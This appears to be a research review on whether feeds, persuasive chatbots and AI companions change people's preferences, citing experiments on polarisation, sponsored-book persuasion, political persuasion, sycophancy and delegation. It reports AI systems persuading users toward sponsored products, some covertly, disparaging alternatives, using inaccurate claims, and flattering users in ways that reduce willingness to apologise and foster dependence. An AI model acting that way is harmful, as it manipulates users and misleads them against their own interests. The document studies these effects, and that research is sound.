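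In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues looked for the effects that critics had attributed to YouTube. They ran four experiments, with a total of 8,883 people, on a site they built to resemble YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others, two did.

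The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than those who received balanced ones. But picking at random from the slanted lists would have produced a shift of about the same size. Most of the change in viewing could therefore have come from which videos were recommended, without any change in taste.

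The recommendations hardly changed people's opinions about policy. Nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues showed people fixed sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or did not, and the growing extremity made no detectable difference. The experiments were large enough to detect fairly small effects, but they measured opinions about public policy, which many people had formed long before, rather than preferences about what to watch.

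A sceptic can fairly conclude that feeds mostly supply existing tastes. Earlier research on YouTube, which Milli and colleagues review, found that people often reach extreme channels through their subscriptions or through links on other sites. If feeds were radicalising people on a large scale and as quickly as popular accounts suggest, experiments of this size should have found more evidence of it than they did.

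The usual reply is that the experiments were too short. Participants in the YouTube studies watched for an average of 23 minutes, which is long by the standards of persuasion research, but many people watch that much in a single morning. If a feed shifted some taste by 0.02 standard deviations a month, the shift would be about 0.03 after seven weeks, far too small for any of these studies to detect. After a year it would be 0.24, twice the effect on opinions in the X experiment.

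This arithmetic assumes that the monthly shifts add up, and they may not. The effect of paying people to use their phones less shrank within weeks. Defenders of almost any theory could also explain a null result by saying that the change is too slow to detect, so the possibility of slow change is a reason to run longer studies but isn't evidence that the change is happening.

Two further replies concern what the experiments compared. The Meta study took the algorithm away from people who had already been using it, as did the half of the X experiment that found no effect. Both therefore tested whether an effect reverses, not whether it ever occurred. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) also points out that users influence each other. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that her friends found through the algorithm and shared. If algorithms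 have changed what everybody posts, both groups in an experiment are affected, and comparing them will not reveal the change.

### What simulations can and cannot add

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) started with real Amazon purchases and simulated later ones. For each purchase, a simulated shopper chose either from a recommender's list or independently, and the recommender periodically retrained on the results. Individual shoppers came to buy a wider range of products, while demand across all shoppers concentrated on a few popular ones.

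The group revised the first of these findings a few months later in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which added data on music listening and followed simulated users over two years. Users who took more recommendations often finished with more varied consumption than users who took fewer, most clearly in music. But everyone's consumption became steadily less varied over the two years.

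Consumption narrowed at every rate of following recommendations that Barlacchi and colleagues tried, even when simulated users ignored the recommender completely. The recommender therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the narrowing alone does not show that recommenders narrow people's tastes. A likely cause is the researchers' rule for independent choices, in which 40% of a user's options are popular items, 40% are items the user has already consumed often, and only 20% are new to the user.

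Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, use a rule for opinions as well. In its simplest form, for a user whom nobody else influences, her opinion after she clicks on a recommendation is

xₖ = αx₀ + βxₖ₋₁ + (1 − α − β)uₖ₋₁

Here x₀ is the opinion she started with, xₖ₋₁ is her most recent opinion and uₖ₋₁ is the position of the recommended item. If she does not click, the last term disappears and the other two weights increase proportionally so that they add up to one.

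With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, a user starts with an opinion of 0 and her feed always recommends items at 1. As she keeps clicking, her opinion moves to 0.20, then 0.26, then 0.28, and levels off at about 0.29. If she then stops clicking, it drops to 0.11, then 0.04, and is soon back near 0.

In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, users can limit this drift by clicking less when they notice their opinions have moved too far. But the recovery is built into the equation, because a user's starting opinion never loses its weight. This may not be true of real opinions. In the X experiment, turning the algorithm off did not shift people's opinions compared with those of users who kept it on.

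Every simulation of this kind is built on an assumed rule for how preferences change. It can show that the rule leads preferences to narrow or recover, but only observations of people can show whether their preferences follow that rule.

### A study that could detect slow change

A convincing study would assign people to feeds at random when they first join a platform, before any algorithm has influenced whom they follow, and keep them on those feeds for a year or more. It would assign whole groups of friends together, so that people in one group saw little of what the other group's algorithm promoted. It would also test tastes away from the platform, for example by letting people choose from a plain catalogue. Swapping the feeds at the end would show which changes last.

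The study would have to be very large. A simple experiment needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations, and about 39,000 in each to detect one of 0.02. Assigning friends to the same group raises both numbers. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people even for sessions of less than half an hour.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates, month by month, a switch to a chronological feed and finds that it would increase engagement in about a third of the months. A study that covers a single season could therefore mislead even about engagement.

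Independent researchers can do part of this. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned consenting users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, and combined records of their behaviour with repeated surveys. Its main outcomes include polarisation, mental health and political knowledge. A similar project could include questions about everyday tastes.

To study enough people for long enough, though, researchers would probably need a platform's cooperation. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a long-running control group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, that Twitter had randomly assigned to a chronological feed. The researchers used it to measure exposure, and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. Surveying this group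 and users with the algorithmic feed about what they had come to like would have been a much better test of slow change than the seven-week study on X, although friends in different groups would still have influenced each other.

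## Can conversation with an AI give people new wants?

A feed influences people mainly by choosing what to show them. A chatbot can also argue, answer objections and describe one option more warmly than the others. Its effects can appear within minutes, so researchers can measure them without following people for a year. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran large experiments on what people choose, sign, give and believe after talking to an AI. Many effects were much bigger than those in the feed experiments, but most were on beliefs or single choices.

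### An experiment with sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American readers to pick an e-book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers marked one in five of the books as sponsored at random, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the rest. Some participants used a search engine. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, among them Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The five conditions differed in how the system promoted the sponsored books:

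| Condition | What the system did | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | Put sponsored books at the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | Showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | Tried to persuade people to pick sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion and labels | Did the same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
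| Chat with hidden persuasion | Tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone picking at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first barely raised the rate above that, in either search or chat. The rate more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade people, and the five models did not differ significantly.

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero, and this was the main reason accuracy was low. When the chatbot persuaded openly but without labels, only 22% of participants reported any bias, though those who did were right about 80% of the time. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made the promotion harder to notice but less effective.

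The chatbots praised sponsored books and linked them to the reader's stated tastes. On average they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They also attached warnings to the competing books or described them flatly, and people were most likely to pick a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did this. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that much of the persuasion worked by changing people's beliefs about the books. If a chatbot warns Nora that a novel drags in the middle, she may skip it even though her taste in novels hasn't changed.

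### Why the labels did so little

Salvi and colleagues predicted that disclosure, the obvious remedy for hidden advertising, would weaken the persuasion. With the warning and labels, the share of participants who picked a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With about 400 people in each condition, the true reduction could be as large as 12 points, but even then about half of the participants would have picked a sponsored book.

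The researchers suspect that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not treat the chatbot's description as a sales pitch. The chatbots used almost the same sales tactics with labels as without, and some presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Changing how the chatbot presents the options may protect people better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently favoured it. In the newer experiments, such recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% when the user asked for a neutral comparison table. A table leaves little room to describe one option more warmly than another. But the user has to think of asking for one, and most readers in the book experiment suspected nothing.

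### A book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the condition, and none of the differences was significant. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points in the chat with placement only, and by a negligible 1.2 points in search.

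Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots really convinced people, because people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money. The results support part of this conclusion. Persuasion moved about 34 more people in every 100 to a sponsored book than placement in the same chat did. If all 34 had ended up with a book they would trade for a dollar, the share of people keeping their book would have dropped from about 35% to about 23%, and an experiment of this size would probably have detected that. So the chatbots did not simply push people toward books they had no use for, although a drop of three or four points could have gone unnoticed.

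The dollar offer is a weak test of whether the chatbot created a preference, because it compares the book with money rather than with the book the person would otherwise have picked. Each time a chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five closest matches to the request, one of them sponsored. If Nora asks for a Swedish crime novel and would enjoy all five about equally, the chatbot can decide which one she gets, and she will be as likely to keep it as any of the others. Her taste in books has not changed, though the choice might leave her worse off.

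Two other results fit this explanation. Roughly two-thirds of participants gave up their book for a dollar, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40, so not many can have felt strongly about their choice. People who used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than people who used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. If the chatbot had created a strong new want, it should have raised their confidence or their expectation of reading the book.

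Reluctance to reverse a decision probably led some participants to keep their book after the researchers revealed the sponsorship. They had turned down the same dollar minutes earlier, and accepting it now meant admitting a mistake. They also couldn't swap the book for a different one. Given these obstacles, the 5-point fall in the share keeping their book is larger than it looks. Only about 35% had kept it before the reveal, so about one in seven of them gave it up. People with unsponsored books had less reason to change their minds. If the whole fall came from people who had kept sponsored books, about one in four of them gave the book up after learning how they had come to choose it. Annoyance at the chatbot's motives would explain some of that, since the share also fell where the chatbot had not tried to persuade anyone.

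The participants arrived wanting something to read, and the chatbot largely determined which of several similar books they took. They may have come to prefer that book during the conversation, much as Slovic's gamblers formed a ranking when asked for one. Bowles's test would require checking what they chose later, without the chatbot. Buying more books by the same author the following month would be evidence of a new taste, but the experiment covered a single session.

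### Persuasion about politics

Researchers have studied political persuasion on a much larger scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a version of GPT-4o, moved them by almost 12 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by a model.

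These effects seem to work largely through beliefs. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. But in the book experiment, chatbots that appealed more to a reader's tastes tended to sell more sponsored books, perhaps because taste matters more in choosing a novel than in judging a policy.

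In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. When the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length, it lost its advantage over the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. Its main strength was therefore the amount of information it could supply. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

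Support for a candidate is closer to a want, because it means preferring one person to another. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Donald Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot for about six minutes, and Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one. Facts were again among the most effective means of persuasion, so many people may have changed their view of the candidates without changing what they wanted from a president. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might differ in a real campaign.

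Persuading people to act is different from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants talked to an AI about a real petition and could then sign it with their name and email address. The conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, for example, was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. The lack of a correlation across only eight strategies is weak evidence by itself, but an exploratory analysis points the same way. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people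 who already had. So the AI seems to have led many signers to act on a wish they already had.

A writing assistant can change people's opinions without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one side, and their views shifted towards that side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, extended this finding to issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, with 2,582 participants. Opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Biased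 suggestions also had more effect than similar content presented as ordinary text. Opinions about the death penalty involve values as well as facts, so the assistants may have changed more than beliefs. However, both teams measured opinions soon after the writing task.

### How long the effects last

A substantial part of a conversation's effect on opinions remains about a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions had shrunk to between 36% and 42% of its original size. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, reports that about a third of the effect remained in the election experiment.

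The study of expert persuaders followed people for longer. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

The same team also tested whether generosity lasts. After talking to an AI about the charity Save the Children, people gave on average 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had discussed something else. Talking to professional fundraisers raised donations by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate and detected no effect of either conversation. This is close to Bowles's test, because a new preference for giving should have affected the second decision. The result suggests that the conversations had little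 effect beyond the first donation, although the study could have missed a small lasting one.

Few studies follow up on what people want to buy. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 576 Americans choose between products on a screen, some more sustainable than others, without buying any. Talking for at least five minutes with an animated character raised the number of sustainable choices, whether the character was a beluga whale, a generic woman, or a likeness of Greta Thunberg or Emma Watson. A text chatbot made almost no difference. Of the 287 people who came back two months later, only those who had talked to the whale still chose sustainable products significantly more often than people who had talked to nobody. However, they did not clearly choose them more often than people who had talked to the other characters, and the study included another session in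 between.

All of these experiments tested one conversation or a few, while many people talk to an assistant every day. Repeated persuasion might sustain an opinion or a taste that would otherwise fade, or people might learn to discount the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effects in everyday life may depend on how often people talk to AI. Nobody has run a long experiment to measure those effects.

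### Advertising in AI assistants

Companies already sell advertising around AI conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026), ChatGPT carries ads in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers have used it since ads launched just over eight months earlier. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (August 2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and said that advertising helps pay for the free version.

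The large companies say they keep these ads apart from the AI's answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compiles their official positions as of May 2026. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's ads are clearly labeled, appear below the answer and do not influence it. Microsoft also puts ads below Copilot's answers, but adds a line explaining how the ad relates to the conversation. Google can place ads within or around its AI-written search summaries. Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to choose ads elsewhere on its platforms. Anthropic says Claude will stay free of ads.

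If these descriptions are accurate, current advertising is much more like the placement conditions in the book experiment, which had little effect, than the persuasion conditions. The experiment also shows that current models will promote products effectively when instructed to, so the separation depends on company policy.

Evidence from actual use is patchy. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5% of American adults who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. The same share said they had decided against a purchase because of a chatbot. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that measures brands' visibility in AI answers, examined 67 real conversations about possible purchases and found none in which the user reported buying anything, but people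 rarely return to tell a chatbot what they bought. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) combined conversations with browsing records and found that people who were not already customers tended to visit a brand's website after an assistant mentioned it. Iannelli and Ai, whose employer also sells services in this market, did not observe purchases.

OpenAI says that ads can help people find options they might otherwise have missed. Someone who learns of a product and then wants it has a new want in one sense, but it may come from tastes she already had. Qiu and Mei distinguish product mentions from slanted descriptions, redirected actions and the gradual shaping of preferences, and they argue that researchers understand the more hidden kinds of influence poorly. OpenAI charges advertisers by views or clicks, and charging by the click gives it some of the same incentive as a click-driven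 feed. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more tools for measuring what the ads achieve for businesses. To find out how the ads affect people's tastes, researchers would need to assign users at random to see ads or not, and follow both groups for months. Comparing users on the free and cheap Go plans, who see ads, with subscribers to the ad-free plans would not be enough, because the two groups probably differ in income and in how they use ChatGPT.

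## Can convenience and companionship change wants without any persuasion?

A provider can change what someone wants without trying to persuade them. Nora's assistant can do this just by continuing to make it easier to stay in than to go to the cinema. An AI companion can do it by offering company that takes less effort than a friend does.

### How an easier option can change a ranking

Suppose Nora gets 8 points of enjoyment from a film at the cinema, minus 3 for the effort of the trip. She gets 6 points from an evening of television, minus 2 for searching through menus. She chooses the cinema, since 5 is more than 4. Once the assistant does the searching, she gets the full 6 points from television and stays in. Her choice has changed without any change in her preferences, because she would go out again if the assistant broke down.

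After a year at home, the same trip may feel like 5 points of effort. The cinema is then worth 3, and she would choose television even if she had to search the menus herself. This change would count as a new preference under Bowles's test, because it would show up outside the setting that produced it.

Other factors in Nora's choice can change too. She may enjoy long films less because she is out of practice at following them. Opening the assistant may become such a habit that she no longer considers doing anything else. Or she may let the assistant decide what is worth watching and stop forming her own opinions about it.

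The provider's records would show only that she stayed in again. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both, and that a chatbot user's next request may likewise depend partly on the chatbot's previous replies.

### Giving up sooner after getting help

Some experimental evidence suggests that easy help makes people less willing to do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong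 answers carried no penalty.

On those last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. The skips matter more here because skipping is a choice, while solving a problem depends on ability. Someone who skips a problem when there is no penalty for a wrong answer has decided that trying isn't worth the effort.

The first experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with an assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. A second, larger experiment tested everyone's ability beforehand. People who had lost the assistant then solved 71% of the problems and the control group solved 77%, a smaller gap than in the first experiment. They skipped 10% and the control group skipped 7%, a difference that could have been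 due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had lost the assistant skipped 8% of the questions and the control group skipped 1%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Unaided work then feels harder, just as the cinema trip came to feel like 5 points of effort instead of 3, and help becomes more attractive the next time. But the experiments did not measure how hard the work felt, and there are more mundane explanations for the results. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems, and some people in the other group may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a tool. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so any impatience may have faded within hours.

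How people use the assistant may also matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later skipped 13% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations skipped 5%. The two groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but they chose how to use the assistant, so they may have differed in other ways.

There is less evidence that delegation changes what people care about than that it changes what they can do. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive dependence on AI, people who knew heavy users described them as caring less about their own original thinking. But these are onlookers' impressions, and the heavy users may have cared less to begin with.

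### When friends become the slower alternative

Friends take more effort than a chatbot because they are sometimes busy, need to hear the background, and may disagree. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people regularly take personal problems to a chatbot that agrees with them. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o.

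People who used the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the chatbot and to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral chatbot. This difference appeared early and then persisted, so it may not reflect a gradual change in taste. People may have wanted to feel understood all along, and the flattering chatbot made them feel more understood.

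Participants' ratings of their interactions with other people are more revealing, because their friends were presumably the same as before. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those who used the neutral one, although they spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute much of the difference to a change in the standard of comparison. Users of the neutral chatbot still felt clearly better understood by other people than by the AI, while users of the flattering one felt almost equally understood by both.

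A separate experiment with 592 people found signs of the same thing after a single conversation. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation, and felt less need to discuss it further.

Of the experiments described here, these come closest to showing that an easy supply can reduce someone's taste for a slower alternative. The effects are small, though, and may have another explanation. The flattering chatbot gave more self-centred advice, and its users said they were more likely to act on it, so some of them may have had worse conversations with their friends as a result. The three-week study also compared satisfaction only among chatbot users, since people without a chatbot did not answer the weekly questions. It therefore can't show whether using an ordinary chatbot makes talking to friends less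 satisfying than using no chatbot.

Flattery can also affect how people want to treat each other. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. The agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. Its users were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, about half a point less willing to make amends, and 13% more inclined to come back for advice.

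Some of this is a change in belief. Someone who thinks she did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise, however much she wants to stay friends. The experiment also lacked a neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving version persuading people to apologise. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

People seem to want flattery without much encouragement. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

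### Wanting more while liking less

Psychologists distinguish between wanting an experience (the drive to seek it) and liking it (the pleasure it gives). The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. If the same happened to a chatbot's users, they would keep coming back while enjoying it less, and a company that judged the chatbot by return visits would consider it a success.

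Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this separation in a month-long trial (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They took Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from 2024, and identified a pattern in its internal activity that made it seek a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern in fixed amounts, they made five versions on a scale from −1 to +1. Toward +1, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while toward −1 it was formal and behaved like a tool. Users could not easily talk the chatbot out of this personality, as they can when a chatbot has only been told to adopt one.

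The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to one of the five versions. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second study, another 1,506 people used a chatbot once and answered more questions a month later.

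After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from higher ratings for the cold versions. The rest came from lower ratings for the warm ones, which fell by only about three points over the month as the novelty wore off.

Meanwhile, participants became sadder each week about their conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it to measure wanting. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, slightly faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Separation distress is an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can be sad that something is ending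 without feeling any drive to seek more of it.

Another result is closer to a changed preference. At the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points out of 100 more likely to seek companionship from AI in the future, after adjustment for their answers at the start. Talking about personal matters instead of politics added 7.5 points. A single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later, so repetition seems to matter. The trial did not track whether people later acted on their intentions.

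The warm versions brought no detectable gain in emotional or social health over the cold ones, though a gain might have appeared if people had come to want AI companionship because it was good for them. The warm versions improved people's mood after each conversation, but by less as the month went on. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

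These are averages, and wanting and liking might separate in some people but not in others. Kirk and colleagues therefore sorted participants by whether each measure rose or fell over the month:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23% of participants who came to want the AI more while liking it less were grouped only by the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who came to strongly dislike the chatbot. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%. If these changes were unrelated, about 28% of participants would show both by chance. The actual share was lower, so wanting and liking tended to move together.

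The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed rising wanting and falling liking. Kirk and colleagues also compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm version, much as they might with a companion app, to people who discussed politics with a cold one. There the figure was one in 11. So the effect is real but modest, at least over a month and by this measure.

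At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot before the researchers shut it down. 44% did, even though it took extra time and their pay was fixed. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people in a separate study who had used a chatbot only once. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so those who signed up for a month of conversations may have been friendlier to AI from the start. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons of warm and cold versions, including the 5.8 points, because those rest on random assignment.

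The age of the model is harder to allow for. Better models might stay interesting for longer, which would keep liking from falling, or they might create stronger attachments. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate warmth of about +0.5, and people reacted against the warmest version. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sat at about +0.28. A company that raised its chatbot's warmth until the chatbot's appeal stopped rising would end up near the setting that also produced the most attachment.

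### Handing over judgement

People also ask AI what they should think and do. The assistant need not push a view on them, because they have asked for one. Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of delegation in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

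Even the most common type of severe potential, distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

People who handed over value judgements almost always asked for a verdict, such as whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and they usually accepted the answer. Others asked for complete messages to partners or relatives and sent them unchanged. In the most extreme cases, people asked Claude about nearly everything before doing it, including whether to shower or eat first. As noted in the discussion of approval training, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

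Besides assessing the potential for distortion, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, but they found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement.

That last result offers little reassurance, because the method could hardly have produced a different one. The researchers counted a case only if the user revealed in the same conversation that the judgement was not really her own, for instance by regretting it. Someone who leaves her partner on Claude's verdict and later regrets it will probably tell a friend or start a new conversation. If her values have changed completely, the new judgement will seem right to her and she will have nothing to regret. The more thorough the change, the less likely this method is to detect it. The researchers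 also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not compare a user's values at different times.

An absence of cases would be stronger evidence if the study had followed the same people over time and asked them about their values outside their conversations with Claude. The study does not show whether people's values change when they hand over moral judgements.

### When delegation is only help

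Most people who delegate a task probably just want it done. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking each about nine tasks from different areas of life. People were keener to hand over travel and communication tasks than those involving their mental or physical health. They were also less willing to automate a task if they expected to lose some of the fulfilment it gave them. Many wanted AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say.

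So people seem to notice what they might lose and hold on to it. But the survey asked about imagined tasks at a single moment, so it can't show how the same people would answer after a year of delegating. Keeping the final say may not protect them much. Nora, for example, has always been free to reject the assistant's choice, but on most evenings she is too tired to bother.

Losing a skill doesn't necessarily distort what a person wants. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. She still wants to reach the same places, and she gets there more easily. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise treats delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the lost skill is rarely important.

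Some wants depend on skills, though. A person who can no longer follow a slow film cannot enjoy one, and will sensibly stop choosing them. Reading long novels, cooking and getting on with difficult relatives are similar, because part of the pleasure comes from being able to do them. Sharma and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that losing a skill does matter if people need it to judge what they value. Such skills include deciding what is worth watching and, more seriously, whether a friend deserves an apology.

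The theoretical paper *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish harmless delegation from "preference inversion", in which a person experiences dependence as a preference. It considers delegation rational if the person prefers help because it does the job better, and she either could still manage without it or accurately recognises what she has given up. Nora would meet this standard if she could still enjoy a three-hour film, or if she knew she had lost the patience for one and didn't mind.

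The second condition is less secure than the first. Nora may not mind the loss only because she has forgotten what she used to enjoy, and indifference caused by the loss cannot excuse it. A better check would be for her to watch a slow film every week for two months and then choose freely again. If her old tastes returned, disuse had probably suppressed them. If she went straight back to the short episodes, there would be more reason to think she prefers them. The two months of exposure would also influence her, however.

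## Would wants freeze, or drift toward what is easiest to supply?

Experiments on feeds, persuasion and companionship have mostly followed people for minutes, weeks or months. The effects over ten years would depend on how a provider adjusts its supply to a person's wants and how her wants adjust to that supply. A slight change in the provider's rule for adjusting supply can make her wants drift instead of freeze.

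### A toy model of both outcomes

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a service gives Nora a mixture of easy programmes and demanding ones. Let w be the share of easy programmes she would like, starting at 0.5, and let s be the share she gets. In each period her taste moves a tenth of the way toward what she got:

new w = w + 0.1 × (s − w)

Her satisfaction is 1 − |s − w|, which equals 1 when the mixture matches her taste exactly.

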